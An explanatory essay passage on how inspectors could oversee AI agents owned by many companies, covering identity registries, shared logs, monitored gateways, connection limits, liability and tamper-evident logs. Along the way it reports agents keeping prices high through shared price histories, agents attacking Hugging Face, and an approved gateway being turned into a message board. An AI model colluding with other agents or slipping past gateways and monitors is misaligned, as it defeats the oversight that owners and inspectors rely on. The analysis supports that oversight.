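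The work grows with the number of owners. If every developer needed a resident team of six, ten developers would need sixty people with rare skills and ten agreements on access and redaction, perhaps under the laws of several countries. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that inconsistent methods among evaluators make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. METR avoided that problem by using the same process at all four companies, but a flaw in that process would affect all four sets of results.

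In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, tentatively oppose merging Western AGI projects and stress how uncertain they are. They expect a merger to reduce the race between Western companies, but think it could also push China to go faster. They are also unsure about security, because one project would be easier to guard and might get more help from the government, but would be a more attractive target for spies. Their main objection is that a merger would concentrate power, since no other project would have comparable AI with which to resist the merged project's leaders.

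The objection about power is especially strong for an inspector because the project's leaders would control both the AI and the inspector's access to it. The inspector could not threaten to warn a rival or take the work elsewhere. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If an inspector wrongly passes one of ten developers, the other nine may be able to detect the harm and respond, but if the inspector wrongly passes the only developer, there may be nobody able to respond.

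With ten developers, an inspector also has ten chances to miss something, which creates much the same trade-off as the choice between copies and different models. A single project is therefore easier to inspect. It is also safer if one dangerous system anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe, while several projects are safer if the other systems can contain the dangerous one. Nobody has good evidence about which condition holds for the most capable systems, and the answer could change as they improve.

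### When agents meet across owners

Inspecting each developer is not enough once the agents it sells begin to deal with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Australian government, sort populations by how much authority the owners share:

1. **Singular governance.** One organisation controls every agent, as when a supermarket chain runs all its own ordering agents. It can give an inspector access to everything it holds, and can change or stop any of the agents.
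2. **Federated governance.** Several organisations place their agents in a shared environment and agree on rules for it. If the chain and its suppliers trade through one marketplace, the marketplace can make record-keeping a condition of entry.
3. **Open environments.** Agents meet through public infrastructure that nobody controls as a whole. An inspector who finds a suspicious agent there may not know whom to ask about it.

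The framework identifies who could act on each risk. At each step, the controls become harder for any single organisation to apply, and some risks are ones nobody is in a position to address. But Reid and colleagues draw on existing research and did not test whether their controls work. They also leave out cases in which the people behind an agent break rules they have agreed to. An inspector has to consider these cases, because suppliers that profit from a high rice price have a good reason to break the marketplace's rules.

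Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a market of AI agents. The first is the design of the market, including its incentives and rules for how agents interact. They would keep the market apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved gateways, and a person would check their outputs before they could affect real systems. An inspector would then know where information enters and leaves.

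The second layer is a set of safety standards for each agent. It gives the inspector the same kind of evidence as ordinary audits, with the same limits when agents work together.

The third layer, monitoring and oversight, addresses those limits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and how often new partnerships between agents produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information, because these might act as the core of a more general intelligence. An inspector could see all three from market records, without examining the inside of any model. But the paper gives no threshold at which a cluster becomes dangerous, and a productive team of engineering agents might look much like a dangerous one.

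The last layer is regulation, which can apply to the owners. The threat of a fine influences the company that deploys an agent, even if it may not influence the agent.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal depends on these layers failing for different reasons. If all four rely on the same faulty records, they will miss the same problems, just as checkers can. Nobody has yet built and tested the whole arrangement, so we have no measurement of how independent the layers would be.

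### What each measure would show

An **agent identity** lets an inspector find out who is responsible for an action. In a typical scheme, each agent signs its messages with a secret digital key, and a public registry lists each key's owner. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it because the agents had no such identity. The technology isn't the hard part, since some agents on the July message board adopted digital signatures on their own initiative.

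A registry could also record which model each agent runs. The supermarket chain might then discover that ten competing suppliers all use the same model and are therefore likely to make the same mistakes. The inspector would still need to confirm the entry, because an owner could register one model and run another, or hide a thousand agents behind one name. According to Reid and colleagues, other controls depend on standards for agent identity, which researchers and standards bodies have yet to supply.

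**Shared logs** let an inspector reconstruct what passed between agents of different owners. The best evidence for them comes from a single company, where the July investigators could trace nearly every message they sampled to its sender. They could not have done this if each agent's records had belonged to a different owner. Logs from two owners can also check each other. If a supplier's agent records a sale at $20 and the chain's agent records it at $18, the inspector knows that at least one entry is wrong, but the check fails if both owners agree to record the same false price.

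A shared log that every supplier's agent can read can also help the agents keep prices high, which is the problem the log is supposed to reveal. In the pricing experiments described earlier, language-model agents kept prices high when they could see the full history of both sellers' prices, and a shared log would give them that history. It would be safer to let only the inspector read the log, or to show the agents only old entries.

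A **monitored gateway** lets an inspector see whatever agents send through it, and can block an action before it does harm. But in the July incident, the software store that became a message board was itself an approved gateway. An inspector must therefore verify that a gateway keeps its users apart as well as checking what they request.

Human approval at the gateway would also be expensive. If each of the chain's hundred shops takes 50 actions a day that affect the outside world, and a person spends one minute reviewing each action, the chain would need more than ten full-time reviewers. They would probably start approving requests without reading them. An operator could reserve human approval for the riskiest actions and let software enforce simple rules on the rest, but someone would have to decide in advance which actions are risky.

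**Limits on connections** make a population easier to inspect because there are fewer routes to watch. If each of 1,200 agents may read messages from only three others, the inspector has at most 3,600 links to examine, compared with 719,400 possible pairs. A limit can also stop errors from spreading. In the error-spreading model described earlier, an error dies out if βρ(A) is less than δ, and ρ(A) cannot exceed the greatest number of agents that any one agent reads from. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, as before, a limit of three keeps βρ(A) at or below 0.15, so the error dies out however many agents there are.

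Few real populations would fit that calculation neatly. If agents almost always pass an error on, no useful limit would stop it from spreading. A shared database also makes the limit ineffective, because an agent that reads the database in effect reads from everyone who writes to it. The limit also applies only to channels that the inspector knows about.

**Liability** can give owners a reason to keep good records, though it doesn't show an inspector anything directly. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to an outcome that nobody can say who is accountable. Suppose the agents of ten owners together cause $10 million of damage, and any one owner could have prevented it for $2 million. If the owners split the bill equally, each pays $1 million, so none of them has a financial reason to prevent the damage. If the law makes the owner best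 placed to prevent the damage pay the full $10 million, that owner has a financial reason to spend the $2 million.

A court would need identities and logs to work out which owner was responsible. Liability could also backfire if a company avoids keeping records that could be used against it. A law could address this by presuming that an owner is at fault when its records are missing. None of the evidence on AI agents described here shows how owners would respond to such a law.

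### Who inspects the registry?

A registry, a shared log and a gateway each put some control back in one place. Whoever runs the registry can remove an agent's identity and perhaps shut down the business that depends on it. The log's operator knows every company's trades, and the gateway's operator can read or change what passes through it. An inspector could therefore still have to trust one party, even when the agents have many owners.

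That party may be much easier to verify than a central AI system. A registry matches keys to owners, which a small program can do without general intelligence, using exact rules that an inspector can test against every entry. But the monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues want requires judgement about whether a cluster of agents is dangerous. With millions of messages to read, an operator would probably give that job to a powerful AI model, and an inspector would have to verify that model with the same imperfect methods as any other.

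For simple records, several parties can check the operator without having to trust it. Web browsers use such a system, Certificate Transparency, for the certificates that prove a website's identity. It works roughly as follows:

1. The log's operator computes a short code, called a hash, from all the entries. Changing any old entry would change the hash.
2. Anyone can ask for proof that a particular entry is in the log. Because the hashes form a tree, the proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 of them.
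3. Independent monitors compare the hashes they have received. If the operator has shown different versions of the log to different people, the hashes won't match.

Chrome also requires receipts from more than one log, so no single operator can hide a certificate. A registry of agents could work the same way. But the method proves only that nobody has changed a record since it entered the log. The inspector can't use it to check whether a supplier's agent recorded its messages truthfully, or recorded them at all.

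Owners could also inspect one another. If every owner inspected every other, ten owners would carry out 90 inspections and a hundred would carry out 9,900. A single shared inspector would need only 100 inspections to cover the hundred owners, which is one reason mutual inspection tends to give way to a central body. Having three randomly chosen owners inspect each of the hundred would reduce the total to 300. Suppose ten owners have secretly agreed to pass one another, and one honest inspector is enough to raise the alarm. Each of the ten then has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of drawing only inspectors from the group. If fifty owners are in the agreement, the chance rises to about 12%.

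This arrangement would deal with favouritism but not competition. An owner that hides information from the public because it could help competitors is unlikely to show it to an inspector who works for a competitor. Developers have so far preferred specialist evaluators, but there are few of them. One, METR, has worked with five large developers and now has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it misses something at one company, it may miss the same thing at the other.

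Having more inspectors in a federation would reduce that risk only if the inspectors used different methods. Inspectors increasingly need AI to review the records. METR's investigators used an OpenAI model to read the July transcripts, and Anthropic used Claude to search its own transcripts. If inspection bodies in ten countries all used the same model to read logs, they could all overlook the same evidence.
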